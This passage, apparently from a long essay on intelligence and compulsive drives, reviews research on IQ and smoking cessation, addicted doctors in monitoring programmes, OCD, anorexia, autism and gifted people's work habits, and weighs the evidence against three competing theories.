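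The Scots who took the 1932 test, all born in 1921, are the best group for studying who acted on the news about smoking. In *Childhood mental ability and smoking cessation in adulthood*, Taylor, Hart and colleagues matched their IQ scores at 11 to health surveys from the 1970s. Nearly all the smokers had taken the test before they first smoked, so smoking could not have affected their scores. Childhood IQ also did not predict who started smoking, which makes it easier to compare bright smokers with other smokers. If bright people had mostly avoided cigarettes, the few who smoked might have been unusually reckless or unusually drawn to nicotine.

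Of the 667 smokers with full records, 151 had quit by the time of the survey. The advantage in quitting associated with an extra 15 IQ points fell from 33 to 19 per cent when Taylor and colleagues adjusted for neighbourhood poverty as well as social class. The 19 per cent advantage could have arisen by chance, although this adjustment may overcorrect.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the more intelligent smokers responded to the health warnings. Their analysis cannot quite show this, because it measured how many years each person smoked before quitting, not the date they quit. A man who quit in 1938 because cigarettes made him cough counts the same as one who quit in 1965 after reading about lung cancer. Intelligence may also have helped people quit before the warnings. In *Childhood IQ and social factors on smoking behaviour, lung function* (2005), the same team found no significant correlation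 between childhood IQ and the number of cigarettes people smoked a day.

In later generations, IQ is linked to whether people start smoking. Corley, Gow and colleagues (2012), in *Smoking, childhood IQ and cognitive function*, found that Scots born in 1936 were more likely to become smokers, and to still be smoking in old age, if they had lower childhood IQs. Something other than health information may already have been putting brighter teenagers off cigarettes. This group turned 14 in 1950, when the first major studies linking smoking to lung cancer had only just appeared, and most of the publicity came later.

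The pattern is clearer among people who grew up with the warnings about smoking. *Childhood cognitive ability and smoking initiation, relapse, and cessation throughout adulthood* (Daly and Egan, 2017) cites a study of more than 20,000 young Israeli men in which smokers scored about 6 IQ points lower than non-smokers. *Mental ability across childhood in relation to risk factors for premature mortality* (Batty, Deary and colleagues) found that people in the 1970 British cohort with higher IQs at ten were less likely to smoke at 30. They were also more likely to have quit, but the link with quitting disappeared when the researchers adjusted for social class, education and earnings.

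Daly and Egan had better data on quitting. They combined the 1970 cohort with another born in 1958, for a total of 16,653 people, and used repeated surveys about smoking between 1981 and 2013. Between one survey and the next, 31 per cent of smokers whose childhood scores were more than 15 points above average quit, compared with 18 per cent of those who had scored more than 15 points below. Some of this difference came from family background and temperament. After they adjusted for these, including teachers' ratings of the children's self-control, their model predicted quitting rates of 27.1 per cent for a smoker 15 points above average and 21.3 per cent for one 15 points below.

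That difference adds up. If those rates held over five intervals between surveys and nobody started again, about 21 per cent of the higher-scoring smokers would still be smoking, compared with 30 per cent of the lower-scoring ones.

By 1981 the warnings were nearly two decades old, and by 2013 almost every British smoker must have known that cigarettes cause cancer. The advantage had not disappeared, which is evidence against the service view's claim that intelligence helps only by giving people better information. A defender of that view could reply that a smoker may know that cigarettes kill people without grasping that they kill about half of those who never stop. This is a fair reply, but it makes the view's prediction much weaker, because intelligent people will always understand some facts better than other people do.

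Education explained about half of the link between intelligence and quitting smoking. Daly and Egan suggest that educated people understand the risks better and are more willing to seek help, but also that they live and work where smoking is less acceptable. More intelligent smokers may therefore quit partly because their intelligence helped them get jobs where colleagues disapprove of smoking, even if they are no better at resisting cravings.

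Ex-smokers with high childhood intelligence scores were about as likely to start smoking again by the next survey as those with low scores. The data allow for a small advantage for high scorers, but it was much less clear than their advantage in quitting. Planning and information can help a smoker choose a quit date, throw out the ashtrays and get a prescription for nicotine patches, but they may be less useful when someone offers her a cigarette at a party two years later.

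These results cannot distinguish the restraint view from the competing-aims view, because neither Taylor and colleagues nor Daly and Egan compared smokers who wanted to quit with smokers who did not.

### Gene variants and quitting

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can Intelligence Affect Alcohol-, Smoking-, and Physical Activity-Related Behaviors?*, used Mendelian randomisation to test whether intelligence causes people to quit smoking. Genetic variants linked to higher intelligence were associated with higher odds of having given up smoking (odds ratio 1.33). They were also associated with lower odds of smoking and of alcohol dependence. A check on the direction of cause and effect raised doubts about those two results but not about the one for quitting.

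Even so, the result on quitting is not strong proof. Li and colleagues did not separate intelligence from schooling. They also found that genetic variants linked to higher intelligence went with less walking and exercise. They suggest that desk jobs might explain this, but the finding fits badly with the idea that intelligent people generally take better care of themselves.

*The shared genetic architecture of smoking behaviours and psychiatric disorders* reports no link between a polygenic score for intelligence and giving up smoking among older English adults (an odds ratio of 1.00, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.09). Both this result and Li and colleagues' finding on quitting could be right, even though they seem to conflict, because such scores capture only a small part of the differences in intelligence between people. If this score captured 5 per cent of the variation, an effect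 as large as the one Li and colleagues found would produce an odds ratio of only about 1.07, which is inside the margin of error.

### Addicted doctors

Doctors are a useful group for studying what happens after addiction begins because they are well above average in intelligence, they know what drugs do to the body, and many can get drugs easily. About 10 to 12 per cent of American doctors develop a substance use disorder, according to *Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians* (McLellan, Skipper and colleagues, 2008). Intelligence and medical knowledge together are therefore not enough to prevent addiction.

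Doctors face unusual temptation, so the figure does not rule out that intelligence gives some protection. *The Continuing Care Model of Substance Use Treatment* describes their exposure to addictive drugs at work as nearly continual. An accountant with the same IQ and the same weakness for opioids would not have that access at work. *Monitoring outcomes of substance use disorder among healthcare professionals in Utah* also points to long shifts and stressful decisions, and cites an estimate that the risk is especially high in anaesthesia and emergency medicine.

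McLellan and colleagues followed 904 doctors who entered monitoring programmes in 16 American states between 1995 and 2001. Half had a problem mainly with alcohol and just over a third with opiates. They had been misusing substances for five years on average, so a typical doctor had spent years treating patients while addicted. Only 17 per cent had ever had treatment for their misuse.

This fits the service view's prediction that intelligent people will be good at hiding an addiction, and Halsted's colleagues would have recognised it. But doctors' colleagues also help them hide it. *The opioid‐impaired provider* quotes a 1973 report in which the American Medical Association complained of a "conspiracy of silence" about addiction in the profession. A surgeon whose colleagues ignore the signs does not need to be clever to hide an addiction. It is also impossible to know how long the best concealers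 go undetected, since the programmes include only doctors whom someone has noticed.

Most doctors who entered a programme did well. Most spent two or three months in residential treatment, then had months of outpatient sessions and about five years of monitoring. Each working day they phoned to find out whether they had to give a urine sample, and staff usually watched them produce it. Of the 802 doctors whose outcomes were known, 79 per cent were licensed and working five years later. After ordinary addiction treatment, 40 to 60 per cent of patients relapse within six months.

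The study's best-known figure is that 81 per cent of the doctors never tested positive for alcohol or drugs during monitoring, but this leaves out the 155 who failed to complete the programme. If they are included, 521 of 802 doctors, or 65 per cent, completed or continued the programme without a positive test. This is still a very good result for five years, though 30 of the doctors died in that time, six of them by suicide.

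### Ability or the threat to a licence

The doctors had a great deal to lose, and the programmes made sure they knew it, so their intelligence may not explain their recovery. A licensing board, hospital or similar body had ordered 55 per cent of them to enter. The others entered under pressure from families, colleagues or employers, with formal action likely if they refused. McLellan and colleagues knew of no other group of addicted people in the United States who received such intensive treatment and monitoring, so there is no group of ordinary patients to compare the doctors with.

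Nurses, like doctors, risk losing a licence, but on average they probably score lower on intelligence tests. *A systematic review of the efficacy, effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of workplace-based interventions* reports that between 56 and 86 per cent of doctors stayed abstinent in such programmes, compared with between 60 and 94 per cent of nurses. The review suggests that binding contracts and intensive testing may help explain the good results. If intelligence were the main reason for recovery, doctors should have done better, but there is no sign that they did. The comparison is rough because the studies followed people for different periods and did not all define relapse the same way. *Characteristics and outcomes of doctors in a substance dependence monitoring programme*, for example, counted a single unapproved drink or dose as a relapse.

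Delay discounting could explain why testing works. Suppose a doctor values her career at 1,000 and has a discount rate, k, of 0.05 per day. If drinking would probably end her career in two years' time, she discounts that loss to 1,000 / (1 + 0.05 × 730), or about 27, when deciding whether to drink. If a test could expose her within a week, she discounts the loss to only 1,000 / (1 + 0.05 × 7), or about 741. Even if the test has only a one in five chance of catching her, the expected loss is about 148, more than five times the figure without testing.

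The real threat was milder than this, since a first positive test usually led to more treatment and closer monitoring, and only sometimes to a report to the licensing board. But frequent testing still turns a distant loss into one that is a week away, and a person doesn't need special intelligence to respond to that.

The competing-aims view fits these results well. The doctors already wanted to keep practising medicine before they were caught, but for years that aim did not stop them. The programmes made it an immediate reason not to drink. Intelligence may have helped by getting them a career they badly wanted to keep. To find out whether it also helped directly, researchers would need the test scores of doctors in the same programme, who all face the same threat. McLellan and colleagues had no such scores.

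### Functioning and making excuses

Many people with an addiction keep their jobs without any monitoring. In 2007, researchers at the US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism sorted Americans with alcohol dependence into five types, and about a fifth of the drinkers fell into the "functional" type. Like the willing pharmacist, these drinkers were typically middle-aged and well educated, with steady jobs and families.

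The findings do not show that intelligence keeps these drinkers functional, because the researchers grouped people by features such as when they began drinking and what other disorders they had, not by IQ. Educated drinkers may keep their jobs because they have private offices where they can hide their drinking, or because their dependence is milder. Some functional drinkers may also be at an early stage of a decline that a single survey cannot detect.

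Intelligence might also keep an addiction going by helping people make excuses for it, as Ainslie's account allows. None of these studies of smokers and doctors measured whether more intelligent people rationalised more. McLellan and colleagues used official records, which list test results and penalties but not how doctors justified their drug use to themselves. Research on motivated reasoning about politics gives little reason to expect a large effect.

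The relapse figures from the British cohorts provide some indirect evidence on whether intelligence helps people make excuses for smoking again. An ex-smoker who starts again has often told herself that one cigarette will do no harm. Intelligent people should relapse more often if they are much better at inventing such excuses, and less often if they are much better at seeing through them. Daly and Egan found no clear difference. The two abilities might cancel out, or neither might matter much when someone badly wants a cigarette. Researchers could test this directly by asking people who are trying to quit to write down their reasons each time they lapse, then checking whether those with higher IQs gave more elaborate reasons and lapsed more often.

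## Obsessive-compulsive disorder and anorexia

Comparing OCD with anorexia nervosa helps to test whether intelligence affects unwanted drives differently from drives that people endorse. A man with OCD who has washed his hands for an hour wants to be rid of the compulsion and will usually admit that his hands were clean after the first minute, whereas a dangerously thin woman with anorexia may calmly explain why she still needs to lose weight. This difference is only one of degree, since some people with OCD are convinced that their rituals prevent a disaster, and many people with anorexia hate parts of their illness, such as thinking about food all day.

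The competing-aims view predicts that intelligence protects people a little from OCD and not at all from anorexia. The restraint view predicts that intelligent people will be less prone to anorexia and recover sooner. The service view predicts that intelligence makes little difference to how common either disorder is.

### The old belief about OCD and intelligence

Psychiatrists long thought that people with obsessions were more intelligent than average. In 1909 Sigmund Freud published the case of a young lawyer who could not stop imagining his father and the woman he loved being tortured with rats. Freud found him clear-headed and shrewd, and later said in a lecture that obsessional patients usually have above-average intelligence. His patients are poor evidence for this, because few people without money or education could afford to see him for an hour almost every day.

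Across 98 studies comparing people with OCD to people without psychiatric disorders, those with OCD scored slightly lower on full IQ tests and on verbal questions, though still within the normal range. The gap was moderate on "performance" tests, such as copying a pattern with coloured blocks. By the usual conventions, a small gap is about 3 IQ points and a moderate one is 7 or 8. Many performance tests are timed, so someone who checks every block before moving on will lose points even if they are just as able to solve the puzzle. The performance results also come from only 13 comparisons, against 55 for verbal scores.

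Slowness probably does not fully explain the lower scores of people with OCD. Uhre, Ritter and colleagues (2023), in *Atypical neurocognitive functioning in children and adolescents with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD)*, compared 110 young Danes with OCD to 83 without a psychiatric disorder. The patients took longer to join up numbers in order (38 seconds against 31), but they also scored lower on an index of general ability that excludes the separate tests of speed and working memory (an average of 99.0 against 106.6). None of the patients had received standard OCD treatment in the previous six months, so OCD medication does not explain the gap.

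It is unclear which group was unusual. The patients scored almost exactly 100, the official average, so the healthy volunteers may have been brighter than most children. The volunteers' parents had about a year more education than the patients' parents. Alternatively, the official average may be too low for Danish children today, in which case the patients were somewhat below average.

All these studies tested people who already had OCD, and the disorder itself might lower scores. *Childhood neuropsychological deficits associated with adult obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Grisham, Anderson and colleagues, 2009) largely avoided this problem by using the Dunedin study, whose participants took IQ tests at 13 and were assessed for OCD at 32. Of the 700 people with both sets of results, 13 had OCD. Their average IQ at 13 was 103.3, compared with 108.1 for everyone else. With so few cases, the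 difference could easily be due to chance, and the figures are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 13 points for the OCD group to an advantage of about 3.

The 13 people had been clearly worse than the others at age 13 at copying a complicated drawing, reproducing it from memory and finding their way through mazes on paper, but about as good on verbal tests. This suggests that the low performance scores of adults with OCD might partly reflect a weakness with shapes and space that was there before the disorder. However, an earlier analysis of people in the same cohort who had OCD at 18 found no differences on any of these tests.

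People with OCD seem to be about as intelligent as everyone else, or slightly less so. This counts against the old belief, and also against the idea that intelligence greatly improves control over unwanted acts. The small gap roughly matches the prediction of the competing-aims view, but it is close enough to zero to be consistent with the service view too.

### Why insight does not stop the ritual

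Suppose a woman going to bed thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she left the gas on. A fire would be terrible and a check takes ten seconds, so it makes sense to check once. After checking, most people think the chance is close to zero, so a second check is not worth getting out of bed for.

But if the check leaves her feeling as unsure as before, a second check seems just as sensible as the first, and so does the fortieth. She decides on each check separately, so knowing that forty checks are absurd gives her little help in deciding whether to check once more.

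Checking can also make the doubt worse. Dutch psychologists had healthy students repeatedly check a virtual gas stove. The students remembered their last check about as accurately as a comparison group who had been checking something else, but less vividly and with less confidence. Someone who checks to feel certain may therefore end up less certain, even though their memory is working normally.

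The hand-washer's difficulty is slightly different, because he may not really doubt that his hands are clean. Knowing they are clean does not remove his dread or disgust. Washing does, within about a minute, and harms such as sore skin or a missed train come only later.

Insight could still help indirectly, because a person who knows that the ritual is senseless has a good reason to seek treatment. But people with OCD often get help very late. Doppenberg, Cappi and colleagues (2026), in *Advancements in the Understanding of the Genetics of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD)*, report an average delay before diagnosis of seven years for young people today and well over ten for older adults. They also report that nearly half of patients do not respond to the first treatments doctors try. Doctors cause some of the delay by missing the diagnosis, but shame probably contributes too, since a person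 who thinks his own behaviour is ridiculous may not want to describe it to a stranger.

### IQ in people with anorexia

Clinicians have often described patients with anorexia as bright girls who do well at school. *Estimated intelligence quotient in anorexia nervosa* (Lopez, Stahl and Tchanturia, 2010) combined 30 studies with 849 patients to test this. In 14 studies, patients read aloud 50 words with irregular spellings, a test used to estimate a person's IQ before an illness. Their estimated IQs averaged 10.8 points above the norm of 100. In the other 16, which used broader IQ tests, patients averaged 5.9 points above the norm.

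These figures probably exaggerate how unusual the patients are, because Lopez and colleagues compared them with the official average rather than with healthy people who took the same tests. The Dunedin children without OCD, who came from every social class in an ordinary city, averaged 108 on a test of the same family, and the healthy Danish volunteers averaged nearly 107. Compared with these groups, an average of 106 is not high. The reading test also favours people with a good education, since it depends on having met the words before.

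About half of the studies that used the broader tests found almost no advantage, and the rest found one of around 11 points. Lopez and colleagues could not explain this difference by the patients' age or weight, or by whether they were in hospital.

Starvation could also have lowered the scores on the broader tests. *The relationship between premorbid intelligence and symptoms of severe anorexia nervosa* compares 12 extremely underweight patients with only ten healthy people. The patients' current IQs had fallen below estimates of their earlier ones, particularly on performance tests. If starvation often had this effect, thinner patients should have done worse on the broader tests, but Lopez and colleagues found no such link across the studies they combined.

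Genetic data avoid both problems and suggest a very weak link. *Genome-wide analysis of anorexia nervosa and major psychiatric disorders and related traits* (Bang, Bahrami and colleagues, 2023) estimated a genetic correlation of 0.10 between anorexia and intelligence. Of the 36 places in the genome it found to affect both, 21 affected them in the same direction and 15 in opposite directions.

Weak evidence suggests that intelligence helps people recover. Four of the studies that Lopez and colleagues collected tested both ill and recovered women, and in each the recovered women scored 2 to 6 points higher. But the studies included only 64 recovered women in total, and if there were no real difference, all four results would still point that way about one time in sixteen. The difference might also arise because more intelligent patients are more likely to stay in treatment, an earlier finding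 that Lopez and colleagues mention. Intelligence would still be helping in that case, which would fit the restraint view. But a woman who stays in treatment may already have begun to want to get better, in which case the competing-aims view explains the difference equally well.

### School grades before the illness

School grades have one advantage over hospital tests because they usually predate the diagnosis. *School achievement in adolescence and the risk of mental disorders*, which used Finnish national registers, found that pupils with better grades had lower rates of every kind of mental disorder it examined except eating disorders. The rate of eating disorders rose by 25 per cent with each standard deviation increase in grades, after adjustment for parents' income, education and mental health.

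*Association of Higher Parental and Grandparental Education and Higher School Grades* followed 13,376 Swedish women and found a much larger difference. Those with the highest grades had 7.7 times the rate of hospital admission for eating disorders, but the margin of error was very wide, so the Finnish figure is a better guide.

The difference between good grades and intelligence matters more for anorexia than for most disorders. *Relationships between educational achievement, intelligence, and perfectionism in adolescents with eating disorders* found that many young patients were in academically demanding school tracks, but some had lower IQs than was normal for those tracks. Perfectionism was associated with school achievement regardless of IQ. If a girl rewrites an essay four times and applies the same standards to her weight, perfectionism could explain both her illness and why her marks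 are better than her IQ would predict.

An academic environment does not seem to be harmful in itself. *Do disordered eating behaviours in girls vary by school characteristics?*, a study of British girls, found that 16-year-olds at schools with better exam results had about 40 per cent lower odds of reporting that they had fasted to control their weight. Girls at all-girls schools were more likely to report fasting, vomiting or similar behaviour. The data come from a questionnaire, so they include many girls who will never have anorexia, but they do not depend on whether a girl's parents took her to a doctor.

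### Patience in the service of starvation

Most people who try to lose weight fail because food is in front of them now and the weight loss is weeks away. Someone who discounts delayed rewards very little can keep turning down food because she values next month's weight loss almost as much as she would if it were immediate. More intelligent people tend to discount delayed rewards slightly less.

Experiments partly support the genetic link between anorexia and patience. In a New York study, women with anorexia were more willing than healthy women to wait for a larger sum of money instead of taking a smaller one immediately. The difference disappeared after treatment restored their weight, and some other teams have found no difference even in patients who were still ill. Starvation may therefore produce some of the patience, and patience about money may be a poor guide to patience with hunger.

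Experiments on food choice are more directly related to the illness. In one, also from New York, patients and healthy women rated dozens of foods for taste and healthiness, then chose between each food and one they had rated neutral on both. The patients chose high-fat foods much less often, and those who avoided them most also ate less at a meal the next day. Healthy women chose mainly by taste, while the patients gave much more weight to how healthy they thought a food was. This does not look like a failure of reasoning, because the patients consistently applied a rule, even though it was harming them.

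Planning can help in the same way. A sixteen-year-old who wants to keep losing weight has to avoid family meals without starting an argument, remember what she has told her parents, and keep up her schoolwork so that her teachers don't worry. A clever and organised girl will manage this for longer than a disorganised one, and her good marks will reassure everyone. The service view fits her well, and so does the competing-aims view as long as she approves of what she is doing. The restraint view fits only if she eventually notices how the illness is harming her and still cares enough to stop.

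### Family aptitude for education in 1.9 million Swedes

The largest comparison of these disorders with addiction is a Swedish study of 1,886,190 people born between 1973 and 1995, *The moderation of genetic risk* (Kendler, Ohlsson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scored each person's family aptitude for education from how far about 40 relatives had gone in school, correcting for relatives who had lived together. They then examined how this score was related to ten psychiatric disorders, allowing for how common each disorder was in the person's family.

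The table shows the change in five of the disorders when family aptitude was one standard deviation higher. The last column is approximate because it divides the change by the number of people diagnosed.

| Disorder | Share of people diagnosed | Change per 10,000 people | Change relative to all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use disorder | 5.6% | 115 fewer | About 20% fewer |
| Alcohol use disorder | 3.8% | 82 fewer | About 22% fewer |
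| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 1.3% | 8 more | About 6% more |
| Anorexia nervosa | 0.5% | 13 more | About 26% more |
| Bulimia nervosa | 0.3% | 6 more | About 19% more |

The increases were much smaller than the decreases, with about seven fewer diagnoses of drug or alcohol disorder for every extra person with anorexia, bulimia or OCD. But anorexia is rare, so 13 more cases in 10,000 is a substantial proportional increase in risk, close to the 25 per cent increase for eating disorders in Finland.

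The aptitude score does not measure IQ, since relatives may stay in school because they are hard-working, calm or anxious to please, as well as because they are clever. For men, Kendler and colleagues used the army's IQ test and its rating of how well each man coped with stress to estimate how much of the effect was explained by intelligence. IQ accounted for about a third of the link between family aptitude and alcohol use disorder, and a little less for drugs. They did not repeat this for anorexia, bulimia or OCD because too few men had these disorders for a stable estimate. Perfectionism, rather than intelligence, could therefore run in the families with more anorexia.

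Differences in who sees a doctor might also produce the increases. Kendler and colleagues identified drug and alcohol disorders partly from criminal records, which include people who never sought help, but they identified anorexia and OCD only from medical contacts. If half of all people with OCD receive a diagnosis, a rise to 53 per cent in families with one standard deviation more aptitude would be enough to produce the 6 per cent increase. A difference of that size is plausible. To explain the increase in anorexia in the same way, the proportion diagnosed would have to rise from 50 to 63 per cent.

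In *Family History of Education Predicts Eating Disorders across Multiple Generations*, Goodman, Heshmati and Koupil (2014) tested whether educated Swedish parents bring their children to hospital with milder eating disorders, which should lead to shorter stays. Patients with anorexia in fact stayed longer if a parent had been to university, for an average of 36 days compared with 31 if neither had. Parents' income also made no difference to their daughters' risk after adjusting for education. These results are reasonably good evidence that the extra cases among children of educated parents are real, although educated parents may also be better at persuading a hospital to keep a sick child longer.

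The result for OCD is less certain. People with little family history of OCD were more likely to have it if they had high aptitude, while people with a strong family history were more likely to have it if they had low aptitude. This pattern appeared in women but not in men. When Kendler and colleagues analysed people born before 1984 separately from those born later, the OCD results also differed in shape from those for the whole sample. The researchers question how stable the pattern is.

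### The 2025 genome study of OCD

Genetic studies have also found conflicting correlations between OCD and education. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling shared susceptibility loci and Mendelian genetic associations*, estimated that education had a genetic correlation of 0.35 with OCD and 0.23 with anorexia. The OCD figure relied on a 2018 study with only 2,688 cases. Strom, Gerring and colleagues (2025), in *Genome-wide analyses identify 30 loci associated with obsessive–compulsive disorder*, found a negative correlation between OCD and education using twenty times as many cases (53,660) and more than two million people without OCD.

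The two studies also recruited people differently, so the larger one is not necessarily more reliable, though larger studies usually are. The 2018 cases came mainly through clinics. In the new study, 30,167 cases were 23andMe customers who reported a diagnosis. Clinicians had assessed another 9,089, and the rest came from health records, biobanks and projects that had recruited people for a different psychiatric disorder.

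Recruiting through clinics can create a false positive genetic correlation between OCD and education. Graduates with OCD may be more likely than others with the disorder to find a specialist and agree to give blood for research. Suppose half of a country's population has a degree, and so do half of a group of 1,000 people with OCD. If 40 per cent of the graduates in the group and 20 per cent of the others take part, the study will contain 200 graduates and 100 non-graduates. People with OCD will then appear to carry more of the gene variants linked to education than the general population does.

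Self-reported diagnoses could push the result the other way. Some people who say they have OCD may have depression or general anxiety instead. Chen and colleagues found a negative genetic correlation between education and depression, so including many such people by mistake would tend to produce a negative correlation for OCD as well. Consistent with such errors, common gene variants explained about 16 per cent of the differences in risk among clinician-assessed cases, but only about 7 per cent in the whole study. Still, the groups were genetically similar enough for Strom and colleagues to treat them as having the same disorder.

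Neither correlation seems reliable. The Swedish family data suggest the true correlation may be close to zero, since people with more OCD in their families had no more or less aptitude for education than other people.

Strom and colleagues also found that variants that raise the risk of OCD tend to lower the risk of alcohol dependence, but many surveys have found that people with OCD are more likely to have alcohol problems. In the Dunedin study, three of the 13 people with OCD were dependent on alcohol or another drug. Both findings could be true. Someone may inherit a cautious temperament that makes heavy drinking unlikely, develop OCD, and then start drinking because it eases the obsessions.

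Recruitment might be responsible here too. People who are badly addicted to alcohol are probably less likely to buy a genetic test or keep an appointment at an OCD clinic. If so, OCD studies will include too few heavy drinkers, and the variants linked to drinking will look rarer in people with OCD than they are.

### Compulsive and impulsive disorders

Strom and colleagues found that OCD had strong positive genetic correlations with anorexia (0.52) and Tourette syndrome (0.47), in which people have repeated tics. The correlation was weaker for ADHD, and negative for alcohol dependence and risk-taking. They think part of this pattern reflects a scale running from compulsive disorders to impulsive ones. Doppenberg and colleagues describe other work in which OCD, anorexia, Tourette syndrome and anxiety disorders shared a genetic factor.

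This helps explain why intelligence could be related differently to addiction and anorexia. Foresight and patience help someone resist an urge to drink, but a girl with anorexia may already have more than enough of both.

The scale does not fit every case. Addiction often becomes more compulsive over time. Bulimia, which involves binges that people feel unable to stop, was slightly more common in Swedish families with high aptitude. The genetic evidence also comes almost entirely from people of European ancestry.

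The evidence on anorexia counts against the restraint view. If intelligence generally held narrow drives in check, anorexia should be rarer among people who do well at school and in families that value education, but it is somewhat more common in both. The genetic correlation between intelligence and anorexia is weak but positive, so there is no sign so far that intelligence itself protects people. It might still do so slightly, if grades and family aptitude mostly measure perfectionism.

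OCD poses a problem for the competing-aims view. Most people with OCD want to stop, so if intelligence strengthens whichever aims a person approves of, it should help them stop. At best it seems to help a little. The view's defenders can reply that compulsions bring relief too quickly, and doubt returns too easily, for planning to have much effect. If they are right, a person's approval matters only for drives that leave some time to plan. Addiction often does, since a drinker can empty the house of alcohol on a good day, whereas a person with a checking compulsion cannot remove everything she might check.

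## Absorbing interests and exceptional achievement

Absorbing interests leave people plenty of time to plan, and most people who have one are glad to have it. On the competing-aims view, intelligence should therefore help people take such interests further, while on the restraint view it should stop one interest from crowding out the rest. Both are plausible, because a quick learner can take up more subjects than other people but can also go further into one before it gets too hard to enjoy.

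### Repetition and intense interests in autism

The two main features of autism are difficulties in social communication and repetitive behaviour. Some autistic children flap their hands or spin the wheels of a toy car for long periods. Some insist that things stay the same, such as the route they take to school. Many have an intense interest in one subject, such as horses or public transport maps.

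*Association between restricted and repetitive behaviors and nonverbal IQ* (Bishop, Richler and Lord, 2006) covers 830 autistic children aged up to 11, whose parents were interviewed about 15 kinds of repetitive behaviour. Most kinds were more common among children with lower non-verbal IQs (measured with puzzles that need little language), but intense interests were more common among children with higher scores, as were compulsions and rituals.

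Courchesne, Bedford and colleagues (2021), in *Non-verbal IQ and change in restricted and repetitive behavior throughout childhood*, followed 205 Canadian children from diagnosis, at about three, until they were about eleven. Intense interests became more common as the children grew older, while several simpler behaviours became rarer. IQ made no overall difference to how many children had an intense interest, but this study had a quarter as many children as the earlier one and could have been too small to detect a modest link. Across the two studies, intense interests seem to be either more common at higher IQs or about equally common at all levels.

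Simpler repetitive behaviour does generally decrease as IQ rises, though the Canadian study found no overall link for that either. *Repetitive and restricted behaviors and interests in autism spectrum disorder* reports that autistic people with low IQs have more frequent and severe simple repetitive behaviours. *Diagnoses and characteristics of autism spectrum disorders in children with Prader-Willi syndrome* reports a similar but weak link (a correlation of -0.24) among children with that syndrome, a genetic disorder that causes extreme hunger.

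The evidence is mixed on whether insistence on sameness is related to IQ. Courchesne and colleagues cite several studies that found no correlation, including one by Richler and colleagues from 2010. A very small study, of 14 children, found more of it among those with very low IQs. In the Canadian group, trouble with changes in routine became more common with age among children with lower IQs and stayed about level among the others.

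An intense interest may require a certain level of ability. A child can spin the wheels of a toy bus without knowing anything about buses, but has to read to memorise the timetable. Courchesne and colleagues suggest that repetitive play with objects might turn into an intense interest as a child develops. If so, intelligence would change what the drive is aimed at without weakening it, which would fit the service view. But nobody has yet shown this happening in individual children. The Canadian children's IQs ranged from 51 to 134, with an average of 91, so these results are more useful for comparing low and ordinary intelligence than for understanding very bright people.

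### When an intense interest does harm

A boy who loves buses might learn to read from timetables and make friends at a transport museum. His interest might count as compulsive pursuit only if it led him to do things like skip lunch every day to copy out routes or run away from school to see a new bus.

Researchers disagree about how harmful repetitive behaviour usually is. *What interests young autistic children?* points out that the usual definition of an "optimal outcome" in autism requires losing nearly all repetitive behaviour, so even a harmless interest in buses would count as a symptom to remove. *Differences and Relationships Between Sensory Profile and Repetitive Behavior in Autism* reports that such behaviour can cause distress and make it harder to fit in, but often helps autistic people manage their emotions. Courchesne and colleagues think teachers could use some intense interests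 to help children learn.

If intelligence restrained these interests, brighter children might have them just as often but suffer less harm. Bishop and colleagues also looked at severity, which in their interview meant how much a behaviour interfered with the child's life. For some behaviours, severity had no link with IQ. For the rest, severity rose or fell with IQ in the same direction as how common the behaviour was. So the study found no sign that brighter children were better at keeping an intense interest from doing harm. This is only weak evidence against the restraint view, because parents and teachers decide much of what a young child does all day.

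### How hard gifted people work

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth began in the 1970s. Its researchers identified American children of 12 or 13 who did exceptionally well on the SAT, a university entrance test that most people take at about 17, and have followed them ever since. *Composing Meaningful Lives* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2023) reports on 334 people at age 50 who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000. The researchers also surveyed 525 people who had been doctoral students at leading American science and mathematics departments in their twenties.

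The table shows how many hours a week they said they had spent on their careers, and on their families and homes, over the previous 15 years.

| Group | Career, men | Career, women | Family and home, men | Family and home, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 48.3 | 43.6 | 33.6 | 40.6 |
| Doctoral students | 50.4 | 44.2 | 40.1 | 52.0 |

These people worked fairly hard, but on average their careers did not crowd out everything else. When asked what made their lives worth living, about 70 per cent of the top 1 in 10,000 mentioned family and about 20 per cent mentioned work.

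People varied widely around these averages. Participants reported the most hours a week they would be willing to work in their ideal job. A quarter of the women in both groups would not work even 40 hours, compared with fewer than a tenth of the men. Most of the study's highest performers at age 33 were willing to work more than 65 hours, according to Medical Xpress (2007). Lubinski and Benbow (2021) conclude that exceptionally gifted people vary as widely as other people in how much they are willing to work.

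Among very able people, ability is a poor predictor of how single-minded someone will be. People who had scored in the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 10,000 gave similar answers about their ideal job. The men and women in the top group were equally able but differed a good deal in how much they wanted to work. The study had no comparison group of ordinary ability, so it cannot show whether gifted people as a whole are more single-minded than others.

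Focus seems to help people achieve more with the ability they have. The doctoral students were roughly in the top 1 in 200 for ability, but they had concentrated on science and mathematics since school. By 50, 19.6 per cent of the men and 18.1 per cent of the women held high-ranking posts, such as a tenured professorship at a research university or a senior position in a large company. The top 1 in 10,000 did almost the same (19.8 and 19.7 per cent). Among people the study had selected as children for scoring in the top 1 in 200, the figures were 15.1 and 12.4 per cent. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of focus, because the doctoral students had already won places at some of the best departments in the country.

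The doctoral students who became leaders in science had also been more interested in science and less interested in other subjects than their peers early in graduate school, and they spent more time on their careers. Intelligence had not narrowed everyone's interests, but students whose interests were already narrow achieved more in science.

It is less clear whether this harmed them. Kell, McCabe and colleagues (2022) tested Freud's idea that great success ruins people, using data on 1,826 of the gifted participants, in *Wrecked by Success?*. In his summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kell reports that those in the top quarter by income were at least as healthy and satisfied with life as the rest, and usually more so. But income is a poor measure of obsession, since a lawyer can earn a fortune without being obsessed with law, and someone who spends twenty years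 on an unsolved problem may earn very little. Good health may also help people earn more.

### Passion that a person controls

Working hours alone don't show whether someone is a compulsive worker or loves the job and could take a month off. The Canadian psychologist Robert Vallerand addresses this difference in his theory of passion. He defines a passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that people like, find important, spend time on regularly and regard as part of who they are.

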